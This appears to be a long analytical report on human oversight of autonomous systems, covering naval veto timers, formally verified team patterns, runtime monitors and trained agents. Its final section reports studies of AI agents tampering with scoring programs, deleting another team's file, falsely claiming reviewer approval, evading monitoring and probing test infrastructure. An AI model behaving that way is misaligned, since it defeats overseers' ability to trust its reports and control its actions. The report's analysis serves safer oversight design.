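4. **Act (level 4 or 6):** A vessel blocks the speedboat's path only after human approval, because this could escalate the situation. Vessels that need to avoid each other do so automatically.

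The operator must be able to interpret raw sensor data, judge ranked options under time pressure and know which steps are automated. The software must explain its interpretations and proposals, and attach confidence values to the interpretations.

Van Tuijn and colleagues claim four advantages: human oversight of important actions, a fast response to detections, an operator who still understands the situation, and the ability to supervise several vessels at once. They also list three drawbacks. Operators may lose track of whether they or the software are in control, a problem called mode confusion. They may rely too heavily on the software's early interpretation and step in late. Developing the many modes also takes more effort.

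The second drawback weakens the claim about oversight. If the software has filtered out the fishing nets trailing behind the speedboat and labelled the boat a threat, the operator is approving a response based largely on the software's interpretation of the situation. The unfiltered view would help only if the operator had time to open it.

### Two experts, then two more

The researchers built an interface for each of the two uniform patterns. Two naval operations experts judged them in a three-step scenario that began with low urgency and ended with an acute threat. The experts did not clearly prefer either level of automation and found that each had strengths depending on the situation. The researchers then designed the mixed pattern and a new interface, which two other experts evaluated in a similar way. The researchers concluded that the preferred level depends on the context and differs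 between steps.

Four experienced people can identify a confusing display or an unrealistic assumption, and their answers gave the researchers a good reason to try mixing levels. But four people are too few to show how common their preference is. If only half of all naval experts preferred different levels for different steps, two experts chosen at random would both do so a quarter of the time. The first pair also judged the other two interfaces before the mixed one existed, so the paper reports no comparison of all three by the same people. It also reports no measurements of errors, reaction times or missed contacts.

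The abstract overstates the result. In it, van Tuijn and colleagues write that the evaluation "confirmed" that mixed patterns best reflect operational, regulatory and technological realities, but in the conclusion they acknowledge that they have not fully evaluated their claims about the mixed pattern.

### When the timer runs out

The mixed team pattern allows safety-critical actions only after human approval. In the researchers' more detailed interaction design pattern, however, "human-approved execution" means that the system acts after either explicit approval or "the expiry of a visible time-to-veto interval", so an operator who does nothing is treated as having approved the action.

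Suppose three vessels send requests at the same moment, each to block a different boat. Each request has a 10-second timer, and the operator needs 6 seconds to assess one.

| Time | Operator | Vessels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Starts assessing request A | All three timers start |
| 6 seconds | Approves A and turns to B | Vessel A acts |
| 10 seconds | Is still assessing B | Vessels B and C act |
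| 12 seconds | Would have finished assessing B | Both actions are under way |

The operator approved one action, was partway through assessing another and never looked at the third, but the system classes all three as human-approved. Assessing all of them would have taken 18 seconds. If the requests arrive 3 seconds apart, the operator finishes assessing B a second before its deadline, but C still goes ahead 2 seconds before the operator has finished assessing it.

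An operator who anticipates the problem could veto B and C without reading them. This would stop the vessels, but the operator still wouldn't have judged whether they should act.

Older schemes separate the two rules. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale has one level at which the computer acts if the human approves and another at which it acts unless the human vetoes in time. NASA's scale for acting also separates them, with approval at level 3 and a preset veto time at level 4. The pictures in the TNO framework draw on the European Defence Agency's *Best Practice Guide for Unmanned Maritime Systems Handling, Operations, Design and Regulations* (2022), which makes the same distinction. If a vessel sends a request to turn and gets no answer, it stays on course under "directed" control but turns under "delegated" control.

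| Scheme | No answer means no | No answer means yes |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 5 | Level 6 |
| Proud and colleagues, for acting | Level 3 | Levels 4 and 5 |
| European Defence Agency | Directed | Delegated |
| van Tuijn and colleagues, interaction pattern | No separate mode | "Human-approved execution" |

The European guide places an "authority divisor line" between directed and delegated control. When a vessel moves from directed to delegated control, authority passes from the controller to the system, but the controller keeps responsibility throughout the operation. In the example, vessel C has moved to delegated control, but the screen still labels its action as human-approved.

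The "in the loop" label has a similar problem. Van Tuijn and colleagues cite *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* for their loop terms. In that paper, Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues studied a disaster-response game in which software planned the work of teams in the field. In the in-the-loop version, headquarters had to approve the plans before they went out. In the on-the-loop version, the software sent its instructions directly and headquarters intervened when it wanted to. A level 4 system whose timer has expired behaves like the on-the-loop version. On NASA's scale for acting, levels 4 and 5 differ only in whether the veto time is preset or depends on the context, yet the TNO framework puts the human in the loop at level 4 and on the loop at level 5.

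The navy could lose a vessel that has to evade an attack while its operator is too busy to answer. This risk gives the timer some support, but it is a reason to let the vessel take certain actions by itself and to label them accordingly.

### A veto in an experiment

*Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that tested a veto on weapons. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences, with three people using each of four versions of the software. In the most automated version, the drones gave up to 30 seconds' warning, then armed and fired their weapons unless the operator objected. Occasionally a chat message removed a target from the list, and the operator had to stop the attack.

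Across all versions, the drones destroyed seven wrong targets in the busy scenario and one in the quiet scenario. People using the veto version and people who armed and fired everything manually both made more of these errors than people using the two intermediate versions. The differences between versions were not statistically significant, as one would expect with three people in each group.

The veto users answered questions about the current situation better than the others did, so poor awareness of it probably did not cause their errors. Cummings and Mitchell suspected automation bias, in which people accept a computer's choice without looking for evidence against it. They advised that control by veto may be unsuitable where a mistaken action has severe consequences, as with releasing a weapon, but could suit reconnaissance.

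In a longer report on the same experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) analysed the time drones spent waiting for attention. In the busy scenario, about 72% of this time came from operators not realising that a drone needed them, and only 11% came from drones queueing while the operator dealt with another. The example of the three vessels is therefore optimistic, since it assumes an operator who notices every request and turns to the next one immediately.

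### Human in name only

In *Humanwashing* (May 2026), Wilson, Swana and colleagues make a related criticism of the phrase "human in the loop". They compare it to greenwashing because it can make a system sound safe when the human has no evident effect on its decisions. They think the image of a loop leads people to confuse being kept informed with being in control. They recommend asking what the human can see, when the human can intervene and whether the intervention changes anything. They also want designers to consider whether the machine acts unless someone stops it or waits until someone tells it to act.

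Wilson and colleagues discuss decision systems in general, not veto timers, but their questions help show the problem with vessel C. Its operator could see the request and could have stopped it, yet had no effect on what happened. The TNO framework is still much better than the vague usage they criticise, because it specifies what happens at each level, including when the timer expires. A naval buyer can find the flaw by reading the full description, but probably not by reading only "human-approved" or "in the loop".

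### Locks and other safeguards

Van Tuijn and colleagues include several safeguards. The timer is visible, and the interface shows which mode applies to an action, so the software does not surprise the operator. The crew can set the modes before the mission. Critical tasks can be "hard-locked" to human-approved execution, so nobody can switch them to autonomous mode during the mission. For routine actions, the system reports what it has done and lets the operator reverse it where physically possible.

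The lock would prevent a tired operator from switching the blocking manoeuvre to autonomous mode to get fewer requests. It would not have stopped vessel C, because the locked mode includes the timer that expired. A visible timer does not solve this either, since C's countdown was on the screen while the operator was reading about A.

The simplest fix would be to split the mode in two, as NASA did, and restrict critical tasks to the one that requires explicit approval. The designer would then have to specify what a vessel does while it waits, such as following the speedboat at a safe distance. Where waiting is too dangerous, the designer could keep the timer but limit how many requests can run at once. The limit would be one request at a time if each has a 10-second timer and takes 6 seconds to assess.

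The system should also record an approval and an expired timer as different events. Otherwise an investigator would find three human-approved actions in the log and might blame the operator for all of them.

The researchers give the interaction pattern the status "concept", so they can still change the rule before anyone builds it into a vessel. Trials would have to provide measurements, including how long operators take to assess a request when several arrive together and how often they miss one.

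## 2018 to 2026: from pattern to verified control arrangement

Under one clause of the 2026 naval pattern, an expired timer counted as human approval. A careful reader can find a mistake like that in the text, but mistakes that appear only when several events coincide are much harder to find by reading. Engineers look for them with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of a system follows a stated rule.

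### Describing, specifying and verifying

Two officers can agree on an arrangement in which the drone surveys and the soldier takes over when civilians appear, and still disagree about whether the soldier took over in time on a particular flight.

A specification is precise enough that anyone with the flight log can tell whether the team broke it. An example is "the soldier's decision must reach the drone within 20 seconds of the drone detecting civilians". A specification can still be wrong. If the drone reaches the civilians after 13 seconds, the team can follow this rule and the drone can still fly over them before the soldier has decided.

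Verification means showing that a system meets its specification. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) uses the term in a strict sense, to mean proving this mathematically. Engineers express the human, the machine and the required property in a language with an exact mathematical meaning, then prove that the system has the property.

Published team design patterns are mostly descriptions. TU Delft's pattern library calls them a useful way to "unambiguously describe" solutions, but a pattern that requires the soldier to be ready in time, without a numerical time limit, can be interpreted in different ways. Some patterns contain parts of a specification, such as the trigger condition in a work agreement. Nobody appears to have formally verified a team design pattern. The nearest work is on models of particular human-robot teams and precise rules for such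 teams.

Engineers who write precise rules tend to neglect teamwork. According to *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026), current requirements for human-robot teams focus on technical correctness and do not adequately capture it. For example, a supplier might prove that a drone's autopilot never banks too steeply but have no requirement for how long the soldier gets to decide.

### The handover as states and rules

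To verify the handover over the village, an engineer would first model it as states (the situations the team can be in) and transitions (the moves between states). The numbers in this example are illustrative.

In the 2023 pattern, the soldier spots the civilians. Software cannot check a rule that is triggered by the soldier noticing something, so this version adds detection software that marks people on the soldier's screen. The soldier still decides, but now relies partly on the machine to notice civilians.

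| State | What is happening | Condition for leaving | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveying | The drone flies its track at low altitude | The drone detects civilians ahead | Waiting |
| Waiting | The drone keeps flying low towards the civilians, and the soldier has not decided | The soldier's decision reaches the drone | Decided |
| Waiting | As above | The drone reaches the civilians first | Violation |
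| Decided | The drone stays low or climbs, as the soldier ordered | The drone has passed the civilians, and the soldier hands back the survey | Surveying |
| Violation | The drone is low over the civilians without a decision | None | None |

If the drone detects people 200 metres away and flies at 10 metres per second, it will be overhead in 20 seconds. The rule is that whenever the drone detects civilians, the soldier's decision about them must reach it within 20 seconds.

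Temporal logic is ordinary logic with added symbols for time. In it, the rule looks like this:

G (d → F≤20 h)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | At every moment of the mission, whatever is in the brackets must hold |
| d | The drone detects a group of civilians at this moment |
| → | If the left side is true, the right side must be true too |
| F≤20 | At some moment within the next 20 seconds |
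| h | The soldier's decision about that group reaches the drone |

The engineer then adds up the steps between detection and decision.

| Step | Duration | Time since detection |
|---|---|---|
| The radio link carries the marked image to the soldier | 1 second | 1 second |
| The soldier notices the marker | 6 seconds | 7 seconds |
| The soldier assesses the situation and decides | 8 seconds | 15 seconds |
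| The command reaches the drone | 1 second | 16 seconds |

The decision arrives 4 seconds before the drone does, so the rule holds. This is a proof only if each duration is the longest the step can take. In that case, every route out of the waiting state leads to a decision before the drone can reach the civilians. If the durations are averages, the drone could arrive before the decision when steps take longer than usual.

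If the soldier also supervises a second drone on the other side of the village, and both drones detect civilians at the same moment, the soldier spends 14 seconds noticing and assessing the first group before turning to the second. The second decision therefore arrives after 30 seconds instead of 16. The second drone passed the point of overflight 10 seconds earlier, so the rule fails.

The rule would hold for both groups if the drones detected them at least 10 seconds apart. A 10-second gap would not be enough for three groups. The soldier needs 14 seconds for each group, so a backlog builds up, and the third group would get its decision 4 seconds late. A planner who tested the arrangement only with pairs of events would miss this.

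### What the proof assumes

The proof and a work agreement both assume that the machine detects the situations they cover. If the drone's software misses a family, d stays false. The formula requires nothing when d is false, so the drone can fly low over the family without breaking the rule. How often the software misses people has to be measured by testing it.

The proof also assumes that 20 seconds is the right limit. If someone raises the drone's speed to 15 metres per second, it covers the 200 metres in about 13 seconds. The soldier's decision still arrives after 16 seconds, which satisfies the formula, but by then the drone is already overhead. A rule closer to what the villagers care about would be that the drone never flies low over detected civilians unless the soldier has decided about them. To prove that rule, the engineer would have to include the drone's speed in the model.

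The design also relies on an assumption about how fast the soldier decides, which a designer can remove. Van der Waa and colleagues already required in 2020 that the machine be able to halt and resume at any moment. Suppose the drone stops and hovers 50 metres short of the civilians if it has received no decision after 15 seconds. It then never flies low over detected civilians without a decision, however slow the soldier is and however many drones need attention. Decisions can still break the 20-second rule, but a late one now delays the survey instead of violating the villagers' privacy.

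The drawback of this safeguard is that a drone hovering beside a village is easy to see and perhaps easy to shoot down. Someone also has to choose this behaviour before the mission, which makes it a form of prior control.

### Players who left their posts

The modelled soldier always looks at the marker and gives an answer. But when Evertsz and Thangarajah (2020) tested a team notation called TDF-T in *A Framework for Engineering Human/Agent Teaming Systems*, they found that real people sometimes abandon the plan. They developed the approach for air combat training, in which software agents could replace some of the many people who play wingmen and enemies.

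TDF-T has diagrams for a team's goals, roles and structure, and for "team coordination plans". The plans are more exact than TNO's drawings because they specify which actions happen in sequence and which at the same time. The software fills in the current names and positions and shows the plan to the human during the mission.

In the experiment, 16 people with a computer science background each controlled one of four marines in the game *StarCraft*, and software controlled the other three. The marines had to form a screen around a messenger, and the human guarded the west side. Eight people saw TDF-T diagrams, and eight had only written instructions.

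| What the player had to do | With diagrams | Without diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Keep formation | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Stay out of a fight in the east | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Move north-west to fill a gap | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Fight an attacker from the north | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Return to formation | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Fight in the west while moving east with the team | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Fight an attacker from the south-east | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

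The differences are large, but the comparison somewhat favours the diagrams. They showed players during the game where to move, for instance to fill the gap in the north-west, while the group with written instructions had to work this out. The experiment therefore partly measures the effect of being told what to do.

The fight in the east is better evidence, because both groups knew they were responsible for the west. Six of the eight people without diagrams went east anyway. They later told the researchers that they remembered the instruction but thought the surprise attack had made the original strategy useless. Evertsz and Thangarajah suspect that the people with diagrams stayed put because a plan had just appeared on the screen, so they could tell it was still current.

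A proof that assumed "the player in the west stays in the west" would not have applied to most of the group without diagrams. The researchers tested how well people followed the plan but did not try to prove that it would protect the messenger. An engineer would need both kinds of evidence, since a proved plan is of little use if people abandon it as soon as something unexpected happens.

### Model checking astronauts and rovers

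Adding up four numbers by hand is easy, but real teams have far more states. A model checker is a program that explores every state a model can reach. It either confirms that a rule always holds or returns a counterexample, a sequence of events that breaks the rule. For the village, the counterexample could be two drones detecting civilians at once.

Fisher, Pearce and colleagues (2005), in *Towards the Verification of Human-Robot Teams*, planned to use model checking on teams of astronauts and robots. They started from Brahms, a language for simulating how people work, which NASA uses to plan missions. People and robots in a Brahms model have beliefs, and rules called "workframes" determine what they do when they hold certain beliefs. A workframe for the soldier might start the activity "assess" as soon as the soldier believes civilians are ahead.

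One of their examples is close to a handover. A robot on Mars has orders from the ground team to photograph two places, and an astronaut interrupts it to ask for a picture of a third. The rules to check include that the robot must drop its original task as soon as the astronaut asks, take the picture in the right place and resume the original task when the astronaut tells it to. A team design pattern would probably show the interruption as one arrow between two frames, although the robot could break each of these rules separately.

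TNO's drawings would need a formal semantics, a mathematically exact account of what they mean, before a model checker could use them. The semantics would have to define, for instance, whether the drone keeps flying while the team moves along an arrow from one frame to the next. Brahms also lacked a formal semantics until Stocker, Sierhuis and colleagues supplied one.

In a doctoral thesis, Stocker (2013) applied the approach to astronauts and to robots in health care. In *Formal Verification of Astronaut-Rover Teams for Planetary Surface Operations*, Webster, Dennis and colleagues (2020) modelled a rover with several competing activities, including helping an astronaut outside the base. They automatically translated the Brahms model into the input language of SPIN, a model checker, and checked it against the system's requirements.

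Their model includes an astronaut who follows predicted behaviour, so the result covers what the modellers thought an astronaut might do. If they added an astronaut who forgets a step, the model checker would examine every consequence of forgetting it. If they allowed the astronaut to do anything, few useful rules would hold. The modeller therefore has to choose a realistic range of human behaviour that is still narrow enough to prove something.

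Fisher and colleagues also expected that some teams would be too complex to check. The number of possible combinations of states grows quickly with team size. Two drones with the four states in the village example have 16 combinations, and ten drones have more than a million. Adding clocks or a soldier's fatigue to the model increases the number further.

### Soldiers who are sometimes slow

A model can use probabilities instead of a fixed limit for each step. Suppose the soldier notices the marker within 6 seconds 95% of the time and takes 15 seconds otherwise. In the slow cases, the decision arrives after 25 seconds, so the rule holds for 95% of detections. If delays are independent, a mission with 20 detections has only a 36% chance of having no late decisions.

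When a model is too complicated for such a calculation, engineers can use statistical model checking. The software runs the model many times with random variation and estimates the probability of failure from how often the rule fails. This avoids exploring every state, but it cannot prove that failure is impossible.

In *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2020) applied the method to a robot that leads a patient along a hospital corridor. They asked how likely the patient was to collapse from exhaustion while the robot was still moving. Their model has separate parts for the robot, its battery and the patient, each with states and transitions like those in the village example. Between transitions, quantities such as speed and battery charge change continuously.

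The patient's fatigue F ranges from 0 (fully rested) to 1 (exhausted). During walking it rises as F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt), where t is the walking time in seconds, e is about 2.718, and λ sets how fast the patient tires. The researchers set λ to 0.005, so a rested patient reaches about 0.78 after 5 minutes and 0.99 after 15. When the robot stops, the patient recovers at a similar rate.

The probability of collapse was negligible for the first 5 minutes and passed 90% after 2 hours. These figures are not a forecast for any hospital, because the model's corridor is endless and its robot starts and stops at random without regard to the patient. The result is better read as an argument for a robot that responds to fatigue, as Lestingi and colleagues recommend. For example, the robot could stop when the patient falls too far behind.

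A model of the soldier could include fatigue in the same way, with a noticing time that increases during a long shift. The rule might then hold in the first hour and fail in the fourth. The increase would have to be based on measurements of soldiers at work, because a guess would produce a probability that looks precise but has no data to support it.

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) recommends combining methods for this reason. Model checking can cover every state of a formal model, while simulation covers only a sample. Experiments involve real people and equipment, but cost and safety limit how often researchers can repeat them. If trials showed that soldiers often need 9 seconds to notice a marker, the engineer would correct the model's 6-second figure and run the proof again.

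### From "timely" to 30 seconds

Writing the rules can take more effort than checking them. In *Plenty to FRET About* (November 2026), Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues described how they turned 146 plain-English requirements into formal ones. The requirements came from an analysis of what could go wrong when a robot helps a person get dressed. FRET is a NASA tool that translates requirements written in a restricted form of English into temporal logic.

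In FRET's format, the village rule would be roughly "Upon civilians_detected Team shall within 20 seconds satisfy decision_received." The fields are the trigger, the party that must meet the rule, the deadline, and the condition that must then be true.

The researchers ended up with 117 different formal requirements. They split some of the originals, which contained several duties, and found that others were duplicates. For example, two hazards led to the same rule that the robot must pause and remind the user to keep still when it detects a potential collision.

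Vague words in the requirements had to be replaced with numbers. In one requirement, "timely" corrective action became action within 30 seconds. In another, a "high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. An expert who had run laboratory dressing experiments supplied the numbers. The process took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with that expert. NATO's draft requirements for human control would need similar work.

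Chakraborty and colleagues warn that a correctly written formal requirement is not necessarily the right one. In one of their examples, a robot was supposed to listen for the user's voice while giving audio feedback, and to stop the feedback if the user spoke. Both requirements became the same formula, which makes the robot stop once it has detected speech but doesn't require it to listen. The village rule has the same gap, since it applies only after the drone has detected someone.

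The trigger word also matters, because FRET treats "upon" as the moment a condition changes from false to true. If a second family walks into view while the first is still there, "civilians detected" is already true, so no new 20-second limit starts. An officer reading the English sentence would probably miss this. The engineer would have to give each group its own trigger.

In FRET, "immediately" means at the same step of the model's clock, so it does not establish that a physical robot stops without delay.

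The researchers formalised requirements but did not verify a working robot. In their published examples, every requirement applies to the robot, although a handover also needs requirements for the soldier. McGuirl and co-authors' modelling method, developed for a graduate course on human-agent teaming, is meant to produce both kinds of requirement, along with guidance on training and staffing.

### Duties, permits and monitors

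Deontic logic deals with obligations, permissions and prohibitions, so it can capture who is allowed to do what, which timing rules do not. *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (Milosevic and Rabhi, January 2026) applies it to organisations in which people work with AI agents, including agents that run on large language models. The paper's catalogue has 46 patterns, 13 of which cover coordination between several participants.

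They represent duties and rights as tokens that participants hold and can sometimes pass on: "burdens" (obligations), "permits" (permissions) and "embargoes" (prohibitions). Over the village, the drone would hold an embargo on flying low over civilians, and the soldier would hold a burden to decide about each group. A decision to stay low would discharge the burden and give the drone a permit for that group only. If the soldier passed the burden to a colleague at the end of a shift, the system would record the transfer.

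Their worked example is a system that matches patients to clinical trials. AI agents assess whether a patient is eligible, but only a physician may enrol the patient. The researchers state four properties in logical notation:

- No agent gets access to a patient's data without consent.
- Physicians make the enrolment decisions.
- AI agents may not enrol patients by themselves.
- Every action is traceable to a responsible person or organisation.

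This is much closer to a specification than a drawing of a human and a machine is. Milosevic and Rabhi call the properties provable and say that software can check them during operation. However, they give the formulas without proofs and list model checking as future work, so their patterns are not an example of a verified team pattern either.

The wording of the consent formula also matters. It requires every permit to read a patient's data to have a matching record of consent, so an agent that reads the data without any permit does not violate it. The researchers cover this case with a separate embargo and recommend a control layer that blocks prohibited actions whatever the agents propose. Without such a layer, the embargo would only state what the agents should not do.

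A runtime monitor is software that checks during operation whether a stated rule is being kept. In the village example, it would start a clock at each detection and report a violation if no decision had arrived after 20 seconds. That report would help an investigator but come too late for the villagers. A more useful monitor would raise an alarm after 11 seconds if the soldier had not yet acknowledged the marker, because assessment and transmission take another 9 seconds and a soldier who starts any later will probably miss the deadline. The drone could stop early in response to the alarm.

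The monitor can check a rule only if it can observe the events the rule refers to. It can record that a command arrived, but not whether the soldier looked at the courtyard before sending it. A soldier who orders "stay low" after half a second satisfies the timing rule. Similarly, a physician who approves every recommendation unread satisfies the rule that physicians decide. A minimum assessment time might catch the most obvious cases, though a soldier could wait before pressing the button.

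Software engineers have already connected patterns to monitors. Hallstrom, Soundarajan and Tyler, in *Amplifying the Benefits of Design Patterns*, added precise specifications to the informal descriptions of software patterns. Each specification captures what all uses of a pattern have in common and leaves room for differences between them. Their method generates monitoring code automatically from these specifications.

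A team design pattern could work in a similar way. The handover pattern's fixed rule would require a human decision before the drone flies low over detected civilians. Each project would fill in the drone's speed, the detection range and the person who decides, and the generator would then produce a monitor for that project. This would be a practical next step because it requires an exact rule but not a complete model of the soldier.

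### Combining verified patterns

Designers usually combine patterns, and two patterns that each pass verification can fail together. The second drone over the village is an example. When one soldier supervises either drone alone, the decision arrives after 16 seconds. Both proofs assume that the soldier is free when the marker appears, but a soldier supervising both drones is not free if the other drone needs attention at that moment.

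*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021) describes a method that makes such assumptions easier to see. Engineers give the human and the machine separate requirements, then prove that the whole team is safe if each meets its own. They test the machine's part in simulation and check it formally. In the village, the soldier would be required to decide within 14 seconds of a marker appearing. The proof would remain valid with two drones, but the soldier could no longer meet the requirement.

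The simplest remedy is to write the assumption into the pattern as a condition of use, such as "the soldier supervises no other drone". A designer combining two copies of the pattern would then see that they conflict because both need the same soldier. A less restrictive condition would limit how many markers can be waiting at once, but that number depends on when villagers walk outdoors, which nobody can control.

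Patterns can also conflict by requiring incompatible actions. Suppose one pattern has the drone hover until the soldier decides, while another has it keep moving whenever it may be under fire. Each rule is sensible, and the drone can follow either one alone, but if someone shoots at it while it is waiting for a decision, it has to break one of them. The designer needs to decide before the mission which rule takes priority, and that choice may be a moral one.

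Software can find some of these conflicts. Chakraborty and colleagues checked whether any system could satisfy all the requirements in a group at once. One requirement was that the robot confirm a command immediately if there was ambiguity or risk. Two others required it to use more than one channel of communication before confirming, for instance when background noise was overpowering. If a command was ambiguous and the room was noisy, the robot would have to confirm immediately but also use more than one channel first.

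The researchers proposed a correction and ran the check again, but they do not report whether the correction worked. They also checked each category of requirements separately, so a conflict between a safety requirement and a communication requirement would not have shown up. Some checks ran out of time, and the tool ignored any probabilities in the requirements.

For each pattern, Milosevic and Rabhi list which others complement it, which it needs and which conflict with it. Designers can use this list to avoid obvious mismatches, but it cannot show them that two compatible patterns need the same soldier at the same moment. Their clinical system uses 15 patterns, which makes 105 pairs, and a problem may appear only when three or more patterns interact, as it did with the third group of civilians. After combining patterns, an engineer has to model the combined team, representing each person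 only once even if they appear in several patterns, and check the rules again.

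## 2024 to 2026: patterns for agents with learned behaviour

A formal proof about the village drone applies to a model in which the drone detects civilians, waits and obeys. Engineers can match such a model closely by writing the drone's behaviour as rules. In their 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues note that NATO counts systems with pre-programmed instructions, such as guided torpedoes, as a separate type of AI. These systems typically behave deterministically, giving the same response to the same input, which makes them easier to control.

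Learned behaviour comes from training on data or rewards. A team design pattern might still label the drone's box "survey the village, but never fly low over civilians", although nobody programmed that behaviour. Engineers rewarded the drone in a simulator for good photographs, penalised it for flying low over people and kept the version with the best score. If the simulator applied the penalty only when the drone's own camera had registered a person, the drone could improve its score by climbing when it saw people or by pointing its camera away from them, and the score would not distinguish between the two.

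A machine can also learn the right behaviour for its training situations and fail in others. For example, a drone that learned to recognise villagers in summer clothes may miss a family wrapped in blankets. Wang and colleagues report that current agents have difficulty with inputs unlike their training data.

### Where each kind of control depends on training

Prior control requires a predictable machine. A planner who bans low flight over civilians can work out from a programmed drone's rules what it will do in a new situation, but has to generalise from a trained drone's past behaviour. Anticipatory awareness is then not enough, because the planner may correctly foresee a funeral procession but be wrong about how the drone will react to it.

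Goal-based control requires operators to understand the system. A navigation system is easy to predict because it treats an unfamiliar road much like a familiar one, but a trained machine may be less consistent. Van Diggelen and colleagues want explainable AI to help operators understand such machines, but if a machine has also learned to produce its explanations, those need testing too. According to the 2023 chapter, people should get better at predicting a system as they become familiar with it, which could improve their control over time, at least until an update changes the system's behaviour.

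A handover works only if the drone or the soldier recognises the right moment for it. If this is the drone's job, it must detect the civilians and then call the soldier, and training can go wrong at either step. Each call interrupts the survey, so a drone rewarded for finishing surveys may have learned to call rarely. If it is the soldier's job, how often the drone calls matters less, but the soldier has to recognise when the drone is going wrong. That can be difficult because a drone that has learned a bad shortcut may fly a track that looks normal.

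Learned behaviour causes the fewest problems for direct steering, as long as the commands go straight to an autopilot with fixed rules. If a soldier gives spoken orders to a language model that then steers the drone, control again depends on the model's training.

### How often current agents cheat

Some of the best current measurements of learned behaviour are for language-model agents, which use a large language model to plan a task and carry it out with software tools. The tasks measured were civilian, mainly programming and computer security, so the figures are unsuitable as estimates for a military drone. They do show how far a trained agent can depart from its assigned task.

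In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 software environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

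| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Goal-based control fails in this way when the operator does not understand the system. The operator set a reasonable goal, and the agent reached it through an action the operator would not have approved.

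A pattern with a box labelled "free up storage space" would look the same for every model in the table, although the worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best. A pattern for a trained agent therefore needs to name the model and version tested in that role.

The scores in the table are less certain than they look. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The ranking also changes with the hazard, so a buyer can't choose the model with the lowest cheating score for every role. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting hostile instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, which is a likely form of attack on a military agent.

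Test scenarios may also elicit more or less misbehaviour than daily work does. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. Some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. In a pattern that requires approval, the approver should therefore record the approval, not the agent that needed it.

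Britain's AI Security Institute found attempted cheating in every model it checked (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). The models had to find a hidden code by breaking into simulated computer systems, within set rules. One model was given a task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. It kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's test infrastructure.

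Cheating did not clearly rise or fall with capability, which AISI takes as a sign that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model. If so, a buyer can't assume that a more capable version will cheat less. AISI also names military decision-making as an area where unintended actions could be very harmful.

### Three hundred clean flights

Suppose testers fly a trained drone 300 times over mock villages with actors, and it never flies low over anyone without a human decision. If the drone's true violation rate per flight is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% when p is 1%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 1%, but not that it is zero.

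| Independent runs without a violation | Highest likely rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Except for very small trials, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same limit. A single violation in 300 flights would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Gray Swan's average over many scenarios is more informative than its result for any one variant because, as the table shows, an agent that behaves well in all five runs of a variant could still cheat in almost half of future runs.

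A violation rate of 1% per encounter may be too high for the mission. If the drone meets civilians 20 times a day, it has an 18% chance of at least one violation each day.

The calculation also assumes that the flights are independent. If the testers fly 30 times over each of ten mock villages, and the drone always behaves the same way over the same village, they have effectively run ten tests, and the limit is about 26%. Changing the light, the weather and the actors' behaviour between flights would make the flights more independent.

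A trial without failures is evidence only about situations like those it tested. This matters especially in war because an enemy can look for situations where the drone fails. If the drone ignores people under camouflage nets, and none of the 300 flights included nets, the enemy can use them to cause an otherwise rare failure every day.

The trial also has to withhold any information the drone would not have in the field. NIST, the American standards institute, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a test with information that would be unavailable in the real setting. For example, a drone that detected the actors' radio tags could avoid every actor without being able to recognise a villager.

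Retraining starts the count again, since the 300 flights tested a version that no longer exists. Repeated retraining can also make a successful trial misleading. Suppose a supplier trains 20 versions of the drone, each with a true violation rate of 1%, and gives each its own 300-flight trial. The chance that at least one passes without a violation is about 63%. If the supplier shows the buyer only that trial, the drone will look much better than it is. The buyer should ask for the results of all the trials and run a new one on the version the supplier has chosen.

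### Limits around a trained machine

One response is to narrow the conditions in which the machine may operate, as crews do with the Goalkeeper gun. If the army lets the drone work alone only in daylight and over farmland like that in the trials, testers have far fewer situations to cover. A clock and a satellite position are better than another trained component for checking that the drone stays within those conditions, although neither can detect villagers harvesting a field.

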